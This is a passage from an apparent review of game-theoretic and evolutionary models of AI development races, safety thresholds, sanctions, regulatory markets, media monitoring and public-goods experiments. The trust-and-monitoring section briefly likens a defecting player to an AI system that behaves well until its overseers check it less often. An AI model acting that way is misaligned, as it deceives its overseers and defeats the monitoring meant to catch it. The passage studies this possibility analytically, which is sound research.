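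These models' negative results are generally stronger than their positive ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms that are level on the threshold cannot pace forever in any equilibrium, whatever threats or promises they make. Above that cutoff, they can pace in equilibrium, but in much of the range they can also race. Repeated games also leave the outcome open. In the five-developer game, giving nothing every year is an equilibrium at any discount factor, and patient developers can also sustain many levels of contribution between nothing and everything.

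Binding commitments do not necessarily narrow the range of possible outcomes. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that, with four or more players, every possible outcome has some set of rules that supports it, including the outcome in which a single developer pays for everything. They call the rules used in the proof highly artificial, and they reach a firm recommendation only by adding requirements, such as requiring a rule to be safe for the player that adopts it.

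Precise cutoffs can also give a false impression of accuracy. In the pacing example, a change in the hazard from 11 to 15 percent a year raises the tolerable delay in detection from eight months to four years, and nobody can measure the danger of future AI that closely. The firms in that model also agree on where the safety threshold is, but real developers may not, and then one company's careful progress can look like cheating to another. A developer's response then depends on what it believes about its rivals, and equilibrium theory does little to explain where such beliefs come from.

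## Evolutionary models of contributions towards a safety threshold

Evolutionary game theory assumes that players imitate one another, so its models don't need to specify what players believe about their rivals. Each player follows a fixed strategy for a while, compares its earnings with another player's, and tends to switch if the other earns more. John Maynard Smith and George Price began the method in 1973 with work on animal contests, as Han recounts in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023). In biology, a successful strategy spreads because the animals that use it have more offspring, while in models of society it spreads because others copy it.

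Equilibrium theory did not determine whether the five developers in the threshold game would meet their target or contribute nothing. An imitation model can show which way a population moves from a given starting point.

### How copying changes a population

The modeller starts with a population of contributors and non-contributors and divides it at random into groups of equal size. Every contributor pays a cost, and in a group with too few contributors, all members risk a loss. The modeller calculates each strategy's expected payoff by averaging over every group a player might join. A randomly chosen player then compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. Occasionally, a player picks a strategy at random instead, which represents experiments and mistakes. These steps repeat thousands of times.

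Under a common copying rule, the chance that one player copies another is

1 / (1 + e^(−*λ* × *d*))

where *d* is how much more the other player earns and *λ* is how strongly earnings influence the choice. With *λ* at 5, a player copies someone who earns 0.1 more with a probability of 62 percent, and someone who earns 0.1 less with a probability of 38 percent. A higher *λ* makes the second kind of copying rarer.

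In an infinitely large population, luck averages out. If players copy in proportion to the difference in payoffs, the share of contributors, *x*, follows the replicator equation:

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × (payoff from contributing − payoff from not contributing)

The first two factors reflect how often players with different strategies meet, and they rarely do when nearly everyone behaves alike. The last factor sets the direction of change, so contributors become more common whenever they earn more than non-contributors.

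In a finite population, chance can move the share of cooperators up or down, so researchers calculate which way it will probably move next and what fraction of the time the population spends at each level of cooperation in the long run.

### A tipping point in groups of five

Suppose that groups have five members and need three contributors, and that contributing costs a player 0.1 of what it has. If a group fails, each member loses an expected share *L* of what it has, where *L* is the probability of the loss times its size. A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four members contribute. The player is then pivotal. With a share *x* of the population contributing, this happens with probability 6*x*²(1 − *x*)², so contributing pays when

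*L* × 6*x*²(1 − *x*)² > 0.1

The chance of being pivotal peaks at 37.5 percent, when half the population contributes. If *L* is below about 0.27, contributing never raises a player's expected payoff, and cooperation dies out from any starting point.

At an *L* of 0.9, players do better by contributing when between 16 and 84 percent of the population contributes. Below 16 percent, most groups fall so far short of the threshold that one more contribution would be wasted, so the remaining contributors stop. Above 84 percent, most groups would succeed without one more contribution, so some players stop contributing. A population that starts above 16 percent therefore settles near 84 percent. About 97 percent of groups then succeed, and contributors and non-contributors both keep an average of 89 percent of what they have. If nobody contributes, players keep an average of 10 percent.

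A smaller danger raises the tipping point, which is the level cooperation has to start above, and lowers the level at which cooperation settles. When *L* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the tipping point rises from 24 to 38 percent and the final level falls from 76 to 62 percent.

The number of contributors a group needs also matters. The table keeps *L* at 0.9 and the cost at 0.1.

| Contributors needed out of five | Starting share that cooperation must exceed | Share at which it settles | Groups that then succeed |
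|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 94% |
| 2 | 3% | 65% | 95% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 97% |
| 4 | 35% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 58% | 100% | 100% |

A demanding target is harder to start working towards, but it leaves less room for free riding once a population has reached it. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) introduced the model behind this example, applied it mainly to climate agreements, and found the same tradeoff.

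### Researchers who follow or ignore a norm

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, apply the threshold game to AI. Their players are individual researchers, not companies, and each chooses whether to follow a proposed ethical norm. The researchers belong to groups, such as laboratories or university departments, that can maintain a shared norm. Following the norm may mean taking extra precautions or turning down a lucrative project. If too few members follow it, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have.

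They simulate a population of 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, with *λ* set to 5 and one choice in ten made at random. Depending on the parameters, the population behaves in one of four ways. At the extremes, everyone ends up ignoring the norm or, in rare cases, following it. In the two intermediate cases, universal neglect and a mixture of followers and free riders are both stable, and the population spends most of its time near neglect in one case and near the mixture in the other.

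Lowering the cost of the norm always helps, though even a small cost can make the norm fail. Raising the expected loss also helps. Only the product of the loss's probability and size matters, so a 10 percent chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of a tenth.

Researchers' behaviour depends on the loss they perceive. In the example with groups of five, cooperation would collapse if players put the expected loss at 0.2, even if it was really 0.9. LaCroix and Mohseni argue that overstating a danger may therefore do less harm than understating it. Their model cannot settle whether this is true, because it leaves out the damage a false alarm could do to the credibility of later warnings.

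Group size matters most, because one member's contribution rarely decides whether a large group reaches the threshold. A player alone always decides this, and contributes whenever the expected loss exceeds the cost of 0.1. If just over half the members must contribute, the smallest loss that can sustain cooperation is 0.27 in a group of five and 0.57 in a group of 21. In a group of 101 it would be 1.26, which is more than the players have, so cooperation fails however bad the outcome.

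LaCroix and Mohseni claim that each increase in group size makes cooperation less attractive at every level of cooperation. This is true as a trend but not for every increase, because the required number of contributors must be a whole number. If at least half the group must contribute, a group of four needs two contributors and a group of five needs three. When 90 percent of the population contributes, a member's chance of being pivotal therefore rises from 2.7 percent in a group of four to 4.9 percent in a group of five.

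They also find that cooperation is more likely to succeed when a smaller share of the group has to contribute. Santos and Pacheco, by contrast, recommend small groups with stringent requirements. The table shows that the two conclusions are compatible, because a low threshold makes it easier to leave the state in which nobody contributes, while a high threshold produces more contributors in populations that get past the tipping point.

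For policy, LaCroix and Mohseni favoured voluntary agreements among small groups, with undemanding commitments that members can adopt one at a time. They saw little reason to expect more from the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting for its 193 member states than from the 84 sets of principles already in circulation. They suggested that states work out the details themselves.

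This advice depends on each group having its own threshold and suffering its own loss. That may be reasonable for a laboratory's reputation or a norm about documenting data, but not for a shared hazard, because a laboratory with careful researchers is no safer from a catastrophe that another laboratory causes. Dividing the world into small groups would give each member more influence within its group without making the group's success more useful.

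### Chance, and populations with a single group

Santos and Pacheco also study a population of 50 players in groups of six, where three members must contribute at a cost of 0.1. If failure is certain to bring total loss, the tipping point in a very large population would be about 12 percent contributors. In a population of 50, that is only six players. A few players experimenting or making copying errors can push the population past the tipping point, so when the risk is high, contributors prevail most of the time wherever the population starts. In a population of 5,000, about 600 players would have to switch, which is far less likely to happen by chance.

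Random choices can also make cooperation look more robust than it is. Suppose that following a norm lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, failure has no consequences, *λ* is 5 and one choice in ten is random. Nobody has any reason to follow the norm, yet about 18 percent of a large population would follow it at any time. A simulation with this much randomness needs to show considerably more cooperation than that before we can attribute it to the danger.

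In Santos and Pacheco's model, cooperation declines as group size increases from 4 to 48 in a population of 50. They conclude that regional climate agreements may work better than world summits. Their conclusion assumes that a region that meets its own target escapes the loss, as with LaCroix and Mohseni's laboratories.

The extreme case, in which the whole population is one group, is the most relevant to frontier developers. Suppose five developers need three contributions to avoid a shared danger, and exactly three contribute. Each contributor keeps 0.9 of what it has, and the other two keep everything. If falling short means an expected loss of 0.9, a contributor that thinks ahead will continue, because stopping would leave it with 0.1 on average. But a contributor that copies the highest earner will stop, and all five will then face the expected loss.

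Members of the same group always succeed or fail together, so those that did not contribute end up 0.1 ahead of those that did. Contributors can earn more on average only if players also compare themselves with members of other groups, some of which have failed. When every developer is in the same group, imitation erodes cooperation at any level of danger, even where cooperation would be a Nash equilibrium.

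Real developers are less short-sighted than that, since they can reason about a disaster they have never seen. They have to, because there is no other world whose failure they could learn from. But if executives look mainly at which rivals are growing fastest, the single-group model may describe part of their behavior.

### Paying to find out where the threshold is

In the models so far, players know how many contributors they need. Developers do not know how much safety work is enough, and finding out takes research. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of contributors needed from one game to the next and lets players pay to learn it before deciding whether to contribute. Players form groups of eight, and contributing costs 0.1.

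Without this information, uncertainty about the threshold considerably reduces cooperation. Suppose that every threshold from zero to eight is equally likely. However many of the other seven players contribute, a player's own contribution is decisive at exactly one of the nine thresholds. The chance of being decisive is therefore one in nine, so contributing is worthwhile only if the expected loss exceeds 0.9. With a known threshold of four, an expected loss of 0.34 can be enough to sustain cooperation. In experiments with people, uncertainty about a threshold also generally hurts cooperation.

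Information is worth something to a player only if it could change that player's decision. Suppose that the expected loss is 0.9 and a player knows that three of the others will contribute. Without information, the player expects no net gain from contributing. With information, it would contribute only when the threshold is four, and gain 0.8 in one case out of nine, or about 0.09 on average. In general, information can never be worth more than the cost of contributing, because an uninformed player can always contribute and waste at most that amount.

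The simulations compare an information price of 0.01 with one of 0.1, which equals the cost of contributing. At the low price, the option to buy information raises the share of successful groups at nearly every level of risk, whatever the assumed distribution of thresholds. At the high price, groups succeed less often than they would without the option.

However, even cheap information does not benefit its buyers in this version of the model. Buyers follow one of two crude rules, contributing only if the threshold is at least four or only if it is below four. Neither rule depends on whether the player's own contribution is likely to be decisive. Both earn less than the better of the two uninformed strategies, always contributing or never contributing, even before the price of the information is deducted.

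Between 30 and 50 percent of players nevertheless buy cheap information. Two of the four strategies involve buying it, so half the population would do so if players chose at random. Payoff differences of this size also have only a weak influence on which strategies players copy. The popularity of information is therefore poor evidence that it is worth buying. The improvement in group success is better evidence, because Fernández Domingos and colleagues measure it against a game that has the same number of strategies but no information to buy.

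Information becomes more useful when a buyer shares it with its group, since one informed member can coordinate several others. Cooperation then emerges at lower levels of risk. But sharing also makes information a public good, so some players rely on others to buy it. When the risk is too low to sustain cooperation, these free riders earn more than the buyers. At higher risk, buyers can earn more, because a free rider in a group without a buyer does not contribute, and its group is more likely to fail.

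Fernández Domingos and colleagues then let players pass on what they hear through a network of 100 players. This makes groups somewhat more successful but leaves fewer players willing to pay for accurate information. Random errors in the reports do little harm because they go in both directions, but false reports that no contributions are needed do much more. In one simulation, 20 players who spread this claim and never contributed reduced group success from 81 to 12 percent. When the 20 kept quiet but still never contributed, success fell to 41 percent, so the false claim accounted for a little under half of the damage.

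Buyers limit the spread of such claims because they know the true threshold and tell their neighbours. False information reached 35 percent of players when fewer than 5 percent were buyers, and 6 percent when more than 15 percent were buyers. This supports paying for independent research into how much safety is enough, even if most developers would use the results without helping to fund it.

Once the false sources were gone, success recovered within 5,000 rounds of copying, even in the worst case. But players in the model start every game with their resources restored. For an irreversible disaster, the relevant measure is the damage done while the false claim circulates.

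### Rich and poor contributors

Players can also differ in wealth. In 2014, Vítor Vasconcelos and co-authors studied climate policy with a threshold model whose players are rich and poor countries. Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, use the same basic setup. One-fifth of the 200 countries are rich, with four times the resources of a poor country. A country that contributes gives a tenth of what it has.

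With these parameters, a rich country contributes 0.25 and a poor one 0.0625, and each group of six needs a total of 0.3. One rich and one poor contributor are enough to reach the target, but a group without a rich contributor needs five poor ones. A rich country is therefore much more likely to determine whether its group reaches the target.

The 2014 model kept the risk constant. Pacheco and Santos let it fall as more groups succeed, since countries may worry less about a danger that seems under control. About 83 percent of rich and 78 percent of poor countries still contribute, and 84 percent of groups succeed on average. When contributions drop, more groups fail, the perceived risk rises and countries start contributing again. Success depends far more on how quickly the rich lose their fear than on how quickly the poor do. Pacheco and Santos assumed the shape of the curve linking risk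 to success, because nobody has data on it.

These results hold when countries can copy any other country. If they copy only their own class, the rich still cooperate, but the share of poor countries that contribute falls to about 25 percent and the share of successful groups drops by about a quarter. A weaker preference for copying one's own class does no harm and may help slightly. Cooperation was more fragile in the 2014 model, where the risk could not rise in response to failure.

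The copying rule probably explains why poor countries stop contributing. When both avoid the loss, a poor country that gives nothing ends with 0.625 and a rich contributor ends with 2.25. With the copying strength Pacheco and Santos use, the poor country imitates the rich one 99 percent of the time, even though the rich country earns more because it is rich and would have earned still more by giving nothing. A poor country that looks only at other poor countries makes a fairer comparison and sees that the free riders among them do better.

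The model therefore probably overstates how readily small players follow large ones. A small AI company might adopt a leader's safety practices because it mistakes them for the source of the leader's success, but it could also notice that the leader has more money. It would have a stronger reason to follow if customers or staff expected the same standards from both companies.

A few poor countries that always contribute, whatever others earn, can offset much of the harm caused when countries copy others in their own class. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) report in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that a small fraction of unconditional contributors can stabilise cooperation in other models too, though the benefit depends on how strongly earnings influence copying. Such a player gives others an example to copy but pays for it every round, so a company that did this would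 need owners who accept lower profits.

Players can also differ in how many groups they belong to. Santos and Pacheco place players in a network where a few belong to many groups and most belong to only a few. Players cooperate more in this network than in one where everyone belongs to the same number of groups, because well-connected contributors collect payoffs from many groups and others imitate them for their high total earnings. Fernández Domingos and colleagues average each player's payoffs across its groups instead of adding them up. Well-connected contributors then lose their advantage, and group success is lower in the unequal network than in the equal one. Whether this inequality helps therefore depends on whether players compare total earnings or earnings per group, and neither paper gives evidence about which measure AI developers use.

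## Evolutionary models of the AI race, with sanctions and commitments

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that developers can finish sooner by skipping safety work. It uses the same imitation method as the threshold models. Later papers add networks, penalties, agreements and regulators to this model.

### Safe and unsafe teams

Two teams race to complete *W* steps of development. In each round, a team can play SAFE, which costs it *c* and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps. Each round, the teams also split earnings of *b* from their existing products in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together share it. A team that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned.

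The usual values are *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000. Before counting the prize and the disaster, a team then earns the following in each round:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays SAFE | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Team plays UNSAFE | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

In a short race of 100 steps, the prize is far larger than these earnings. Two safe teams finish together after 100 rounds, so each gets half the prize, or 50 a round. An unsafe team finishes after about 67 rounds. Its prize is worth 150 a round if it beats a safe rival and 75 if it ties with an unsafe one. The team keeps its earnings with probability 1 − *p*. The next table gives the total payoffs, using the letters of the small games described earlier.

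| Risk of disaster (*p*) | Unsafe against a safe rival (*T*) | Both safe (*R*) | Both unsafe (*P*) | Safe against an unsafe rival (*S*) | Type | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 122 | 51 | 62 | 0.6 | No dilemma | Unsafe |
| 60% | 61 | 51 | 31 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 46 | 51 | 23 | 0.6 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 15 | 51 | 8 | 0.6 | Stag hunt | Safe |

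### The dilemma zone in short races

If we ignore everything except the prize, two safe teams each earn *B*/2*W* a round and two unsafe teams each earn (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Safety is better for the pair when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

which is a risk above 33 percent when *s* is 1.5.

Imitation has a different cutoff. Han and colleagues assume that teams rarely try a new strategy, so a population of 100 teams is nearly always entirely safe or entirely unsafe. What matters is which of these states a newcomer with the other strategy can more easily overturn. In a large population, safety wins this comparison if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *R* + *S* > *T* + *P*. Counting only the prize, this becomes

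*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*)

or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is a risk above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both teams would be better off safe, but imitation leads the population to unsafe play. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

Within the zone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67 percent, or 1 − 1/(2*s*), and a stag hunt above that.

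The model also includes a conditional cooperator, which starts by playing safe and then copies its rival's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it does not make a short race any safer. By the time the conditional team responds, its unsafe rival is half a step ahead. Both teams then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins the whole prize.

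Han and colleagues call risks below 33 percent the innovation zone and advise regulators not to discourage unsafe play there. This advice depends on measuring earnings per round. A prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much, as if the winner could immediately enter another race for an equally large prize. If teams counted their total earnings from one race instead, the pair would do better playing safe at almost any risk, and the dilemma zone would run from about zero to 67 percent however fast unsafe teams were. The innovation zone may therefore suit a company that releases one product after another, but it is a poor guide to a race that happens once.

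### More teams and longer races

With *N* teams, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone stays the same but the upper one rises to

1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*)

where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. It is 88 percent for three teams and 94 percent for five. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if all the others are safe too, whereas a single unsafe team among safe ones takes everything. As in Armstrong's race, more competitors make safety harder to sustain.

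In a race of a million steps, the same prize adds only 0.01 a round, so teams compete mainly for current sales. Two safe teams then earn about 1 each a round and two unsafe teams earn 2 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk, so safety is better for the pair only when the risk exceeds 50 percent. But conditional teams can displace unsafe ones at any risk above 25 percent. When the risk is between 25 and 50 percent, Han and colleagues consider teams too cautious and recommend encouraging risk-taking.

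There are two reasons to doubt this recommendation. First, a conditional team that meets an unsafe rival plays UNSAFE in every round but the first, yet the model exempts it from the disaster. When Han and colleagues let a disaster hit both teams, the cutoff rises from 25 to 50 percent and the excess caution disappears. Second, safety is expensive in the model, taking half of what each team earns from sales. If safety cost 0.1 instead of 1, it would be better for the pair at any risk above 5 percent.

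The long race also includes a simple form of monitoring, in which an unsafe team loses a round's sales if it is caught. When the chance of being caught is 50 percent in each round, safe behavior spreads at every level of risk. In a short race, losing a few rounds of sales matters little compared with the prize.

### A private risk

In this model, a disaster destroys only the earnings of the team that took the risk. One team's safety does not protect the others, so they cannot free ride on it. Safe teams lose out only because they are slower in a race for a prize. The dilemma zone therefore provides evidence about how the prize encourages risk-taking, but little about whether developers would share the cost of a common protection.

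Han and colleagues report that their results for short races barely change when a disaster also destroys the earnings of a safe rival. But a safe team that has lost the race earned only 0.6 a round, so it has almost nothing left to lose. In a real catastrophe, developers would also lose things they had before the race. Suppose a disaster takes an extra 70 a round from each team, somewhat more than a safe team earns when both are safe, and that a second unsafe team adds no further danger. The dilemma zone then shifts from risks of 33 to 78 percent to risks of about 18 to 59 percent. At a risk of 60 percent, imitation would now narrowly favour safety, so a shared hazard does change the outcome if developers have enough to lose.

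### Networks with a few well-connected teams

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams on networks where each team races against and copies only its neighbours. The speed of unsafe teams varies from 1 to 5 and the risk from 0 to 100 percent. On a grid of 1,024 teams with four neighbours each, the results hardly differ from those of the original model. In networks of 1,000 teams where most have few links and some hubs have many, unsafe play becomes much less common, especially if a team's neighbours also tend to race each other. The improvement is greatest towards the top of the dilemma zone and small near the bottom.

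The payoffs at a risk of 60 percent suggest why. An unsafe hub earns 61 from each race against a safe neighbour, but its neighbours copy it, and then it earns only 31. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 51. With dozens of links, the safe hub earns far more in total, and its strategy spreads.

This advantage depends on teams comparing total earnings, as in Santos and Pacheco's climate networks. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's earnings by its number of links, the results are close to those for the grid.

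They also make some teams play SAFE whatever they earn. In the dilemma zone, converting the hubs makes many other teams safe. When every team races against every other, converting a tenth of them has very little effect on the rest. In a long race, converting only the largest hub usually makes all 1,000 teams safe, even at a risk of 10 percent, where teams would earn more by being unsafe.

Each link in this model is a separate race with its own prize. The model could describe a large company that competes against different rivals in dozens of product markets. If a handful of frontier developers are chasing one prize, they all compete with each other and none is a hub, so the result gives little reason to expect inequality among them to make the race safer.

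### Penalties and rewards between rivals

Safe teams can also try to change their rivals' speed. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a punishing team plays SAFE and slows any rival that has played UNSAFE, but loses some speed itself. It might punish a rival by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share its research.

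Such penalties can help even when they slow the punisher as much as the rival. Suppose a punisher gives up one step a round to take one step from its rival. The punisher stops, while the rival slows from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. The rival still wins, but it takes 198 rounds instead of 67, so its prize per round falls to a third. Punishers can then displace unsafe teams at any risk above about 60 percent, whereas ordinary safe teams need a risk of 78 percent. If each team loses 1.5 steps or more, their race never ends, and punishers can displace unsafe teams throughout the dilemma zone.

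Unsafe play still doesn't disappear. Once everyone is safe, punishers and ordinary safe teams earn the same, so the population can drift towards teams that never punish. Unsafe teams can then return.

If a punisher gives up only 0.3 steps to take a full step from its rival, the punisher moves at 0.7 steps per round and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. A penalty this effective can also let safe teams spread in the innovation zone, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. This is a loss only if the per-round measure of success is the right one.

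Rewards work by speeding up a safe rival. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps a round and speeds up the recipient by 3, rewarding teams can displace unsafe ones at any risk above 44 percent. Two rewarding teams would then each move at 2.5 steps a round, faster than an unsafe team, which would be a large speed-up to get from sharing staff or knowledge. But ordinary safe teams accept rewards without giving any, so they soon displace the rewarders. Rewards therefore mostly help safe teams re-enter an unsafe population, and they do not reduce risk-taking in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues favour rewards when nobody knows the risk and penalties when it is clearly high.

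### Agreements that developers may refuse

Over-regulation arises because the penalties apply to every unsafe team. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two teams can first agree to play SAFE, and only a team that breaks the agreement faces a penalty. The agreement takes effect only if both teams accept it. A team can refuse it and play UNSAFE, accept it and break it, accept it and keep it, or play SAFE without accepting it. One type of team keeps the agreement, punishes teams that break it, and plays UNSAFE against teams that refuse it.

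This last type does well because it learns its rival's intentions before the race starts. The conditional team in the original model found out a round too late and lost the prize. Here, if either team refuses, both race unsafely and neither has a head start. At a risk of 60 percent, a team that refuses earns 31, while two that sign earn 51 each, less any cost of making the agreement. At a risk of 20 percent, refusing earns 62 and signing 51, so teams refuse. If no team cheats, each team's own interest now matches what is best for the pair.

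In the simulations with five types of team, open refusers generally dominate at low risk, signatories that punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and teams that are safe without an agreement dominate at high risk. Cheats survive when punishing them puts the punisher at a large disadvantage, partly because some signatories leave the punishing to others. The pattern is similar when an outside institution slows cheats by 0.5 or 1 step a round.

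Han and colleagues model agreements between only two teams. With five teams, a single refusal could lead the other four to race as well. More importantly, letting teams refuse is harmless only if they alone bear the risk. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) point out that voluntary agreements ignore harm to outsiders, and conclude that these agreements cannot replace government targets where such harm is likely.

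### Paying regulators to look

Bova and colleagues study regulatory markets, a proposal in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet them. In the model, 50 regulators each choose whether to be thorough or lax. A thorough regulator pays an extra cost of 1 and has a 60 percent chance of detecting an unsafe company, while a lax one detects nothing. A company caught being unsafe has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. The model also has 50 companies, which can see how thorough their regulator is before they decide how to behave.

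Thorough regulators effectively deter unsafe development here. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, they reduce an unsafe company's earnings against a safe rival from about 60 to 44 per round, which is less than the 49 each company earns in this version when both are safe.

It is difficult to give regulators an incentive to be thorough. One option is to pay them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. A bounty of 1.2 is too small, because a thorough regulator spends 1 and would earn an average of only 0.72 even if every company were unsafe. A bounty of 2 would cover the cost at first, but once it deterred companies, a thorough regulator would have nobody to catch and would lose 1. Regulators would then become lax, and companies would become unsafe again.

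Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying regulators 1.2 by default and taking the money back if they miss an unsafe company. If companies are safe only under thorough regulators, a thorough regulator earns 0.2 and a lax one earns nothing. This arrangement is much more stable, but it can still decay. If companies become safe whatever regulators do, a lax regulator keeps the full 1.2, and regulators stop checking. The government also needs considerable expertise of its own to discover what its regulators missed.

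Bova and colleagues find that a government regulator with the same detection rate would remove the dilemma zone entirely. They still prefer the market because private regulators often stop investing where they cannot deter companies, leaving companies free to take risks in the innovation zone. Their example shows how much this preference depends on that zone. They suppose that neglecting safety in language models carries a disaster risk of around 50 percent and makes development about four times as fast. In the model, unsafe development at that speed is better for the companies at any risk up to 75 percent, so regulation mostly appears harmful. They acknowledge that this leaves out harm to other companies and the public. If that harm equals 20 percent of society's benefit from having the technology as soon as possible, regulation looks much better, and if the harm is large enough, over-regulation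 is no longer an important concern.

### Media reports and users' trust

Users and journalists can also monitor developers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), developers choose whether to make safe products, and users can consult media reports before adopting one. Bad coverage damages an unsafe developer's reputation, which can be enough to sustain safe development without government oversight, but not if the reports are too unreliable or if media access or safety is too expensive. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) also finds that investigations of developers can lead to safe products even without effective regulators, and recommends that regulators be more transparent.

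Monitoring helps users only if reports are reliable and cost less than they are worth, and its success can undermine it. Suppose a user gains 1 from a safe product and loses 1 from an unsafe one, and half of all products are safe. Reports that are right 90 percent of the time are worth up to 0.4 to this user, while reports that are right half the time are worth nothing. If reporting works so well that 95 percent of products become safe, even the 90 percent accurate reports become worthless, because the user does better by adopting every product than by following them. Users then stop checking reports, and developers can neglect safety again.

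Two other papers define trust as this kind of reduced monitoring. *Trust or Check?* (2026) separates trust from the decision to use a system, while earlier models treated the two as the same. A user may adopt a system and either keep checking it or stop. *Trust or Check?* argues that checking needs to be easy, since otherwise companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) studies a general game in which a player can monitor its partner until it trusts them, and then check only occasionally. This strategy succeeds in a wide range of games, even against an opponent that cooperates until the checks become rare and then defects. The paper compares this opponent to an AI system that behaves well until its overseers monitor it less. Occasional checks limit the damage but don't prevent it. If a user checks one round in ten, a developer that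 starts to cheat has ten rounds on average before the user catches it. The model also assumes that nobody forgives a cheat, so a developer in the model loses more by cheating than a real company whose customers have few alternatives.

### What imitation can show about a few developers

The 78 percent boundary applies to large populations, but frontier AI has far fewer developers than the 50 to 1,000 in these simulations. If five developers raced in pairs and copied one another, the formula for finite populations would put the boundary at about 85 percent. With only two developers, imitation would favour unsafe play at any risk short of certainty, because the safe developer could only compare itself with a rival that did better, like a contributor in the single-group threshold game.

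These comparisons use average earnings, which real developers may never observe. When the risk is 60 percent, an unsafe winner keeps its prize in four races out of ten. If that happens in the first race, the winner's rivals will see only that unsafe development succeeded. The models also measure how often each strategy appears over thousands of rounds of copying, which is weak evidence about a contest that takes a few years.

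Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less likely to learn by imitation. They defend their method as a first approximation, because companies and regulators are uncertain about new technology and will probably experiment and copy what works. This argument is more convincing for companies that build many AI products than for a board deciding whether to delay a frontier model.

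Planning ahead would not necessarily make developers safer. At a risk of 70 percent, where imitation leads to unsafe play, two developers that plan ahead could both choose safety. At 90 percent, where imitation leads to safety, they could still both be unsafe, because a developer that expects an unsafe rival earns 8 by being unsafe and 0.6 by being safe.

The results about incentives depend less on imitation. A regulator paid only for catching offenders has a reason to stop looking once there are none, whether it works this out in advance or learns it from experience. An agreement that reveals a rival's intentions before the race removes the head start that makes cheating profitable, however developers choose their strategies. Neither result requires a large population, but both require developers or regulators to observe safety work accurately.

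## Laboratory experiments in which people share a cost

Researchers have also had people, usually students, play games like these for real money. The players at first contribute much more than equilibrium theory predicts, but their contributions usually fall unless there is some way to punish free riders.

### Why contributions fall

In a typical experiment, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token, as in the five-developer game. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 tokens instead of 20.

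*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 experiments of this kind. In the first rounds, people gave 40 to 60 percent of their tokens on average. In the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the others gave almost nothing.

One possible explanation is that people need a few rounds to learn that giving doesn't pay. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested another, which is that many people are willing to give if others do. They had 44 students in Zurich play the game once, in groups of four, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Each student chose a fixed contribution and also filled in a table with how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die then picked one member of each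 group to contribute according to their table, while the other three gave their fixed amounts. A purely selfish student would therefore write zero in every row.

| Type of student | Number of students | Average fixed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more as the others give more | 22 | 8.4 |
| Gives nothing whatever the others do | 13 | 2.0 |
| Matches the others up to about 10 tokens, then gives less | 6 | 9.0 |
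| Other patterns | 3 | 12.7 |

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, though the sample was small, and the true proportion could be from about 35 to 65 percent. Most of the conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the others' average. Only four always gave exactly that average, and 12 percent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above it.

These preferences are enough to make contributions fall, even if nobody learns anything. Suppose three people each give the average of what the other members of their group gave in the previous round, and a fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 0.3 in the tenth. Contributions also fall without a free rider if all four start at 10 tokens and then give 10 percent less than the others' average in the previous round. In that case, each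 gives 3.9 tokens in the tenth round.

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline in contributions to people's tendency to match others' contributions only partly. If developers behave the same way, voluntary safety spending could shrink even when every developer is willing to spend nearly as much as its rivals.

### Paying to punish free riders

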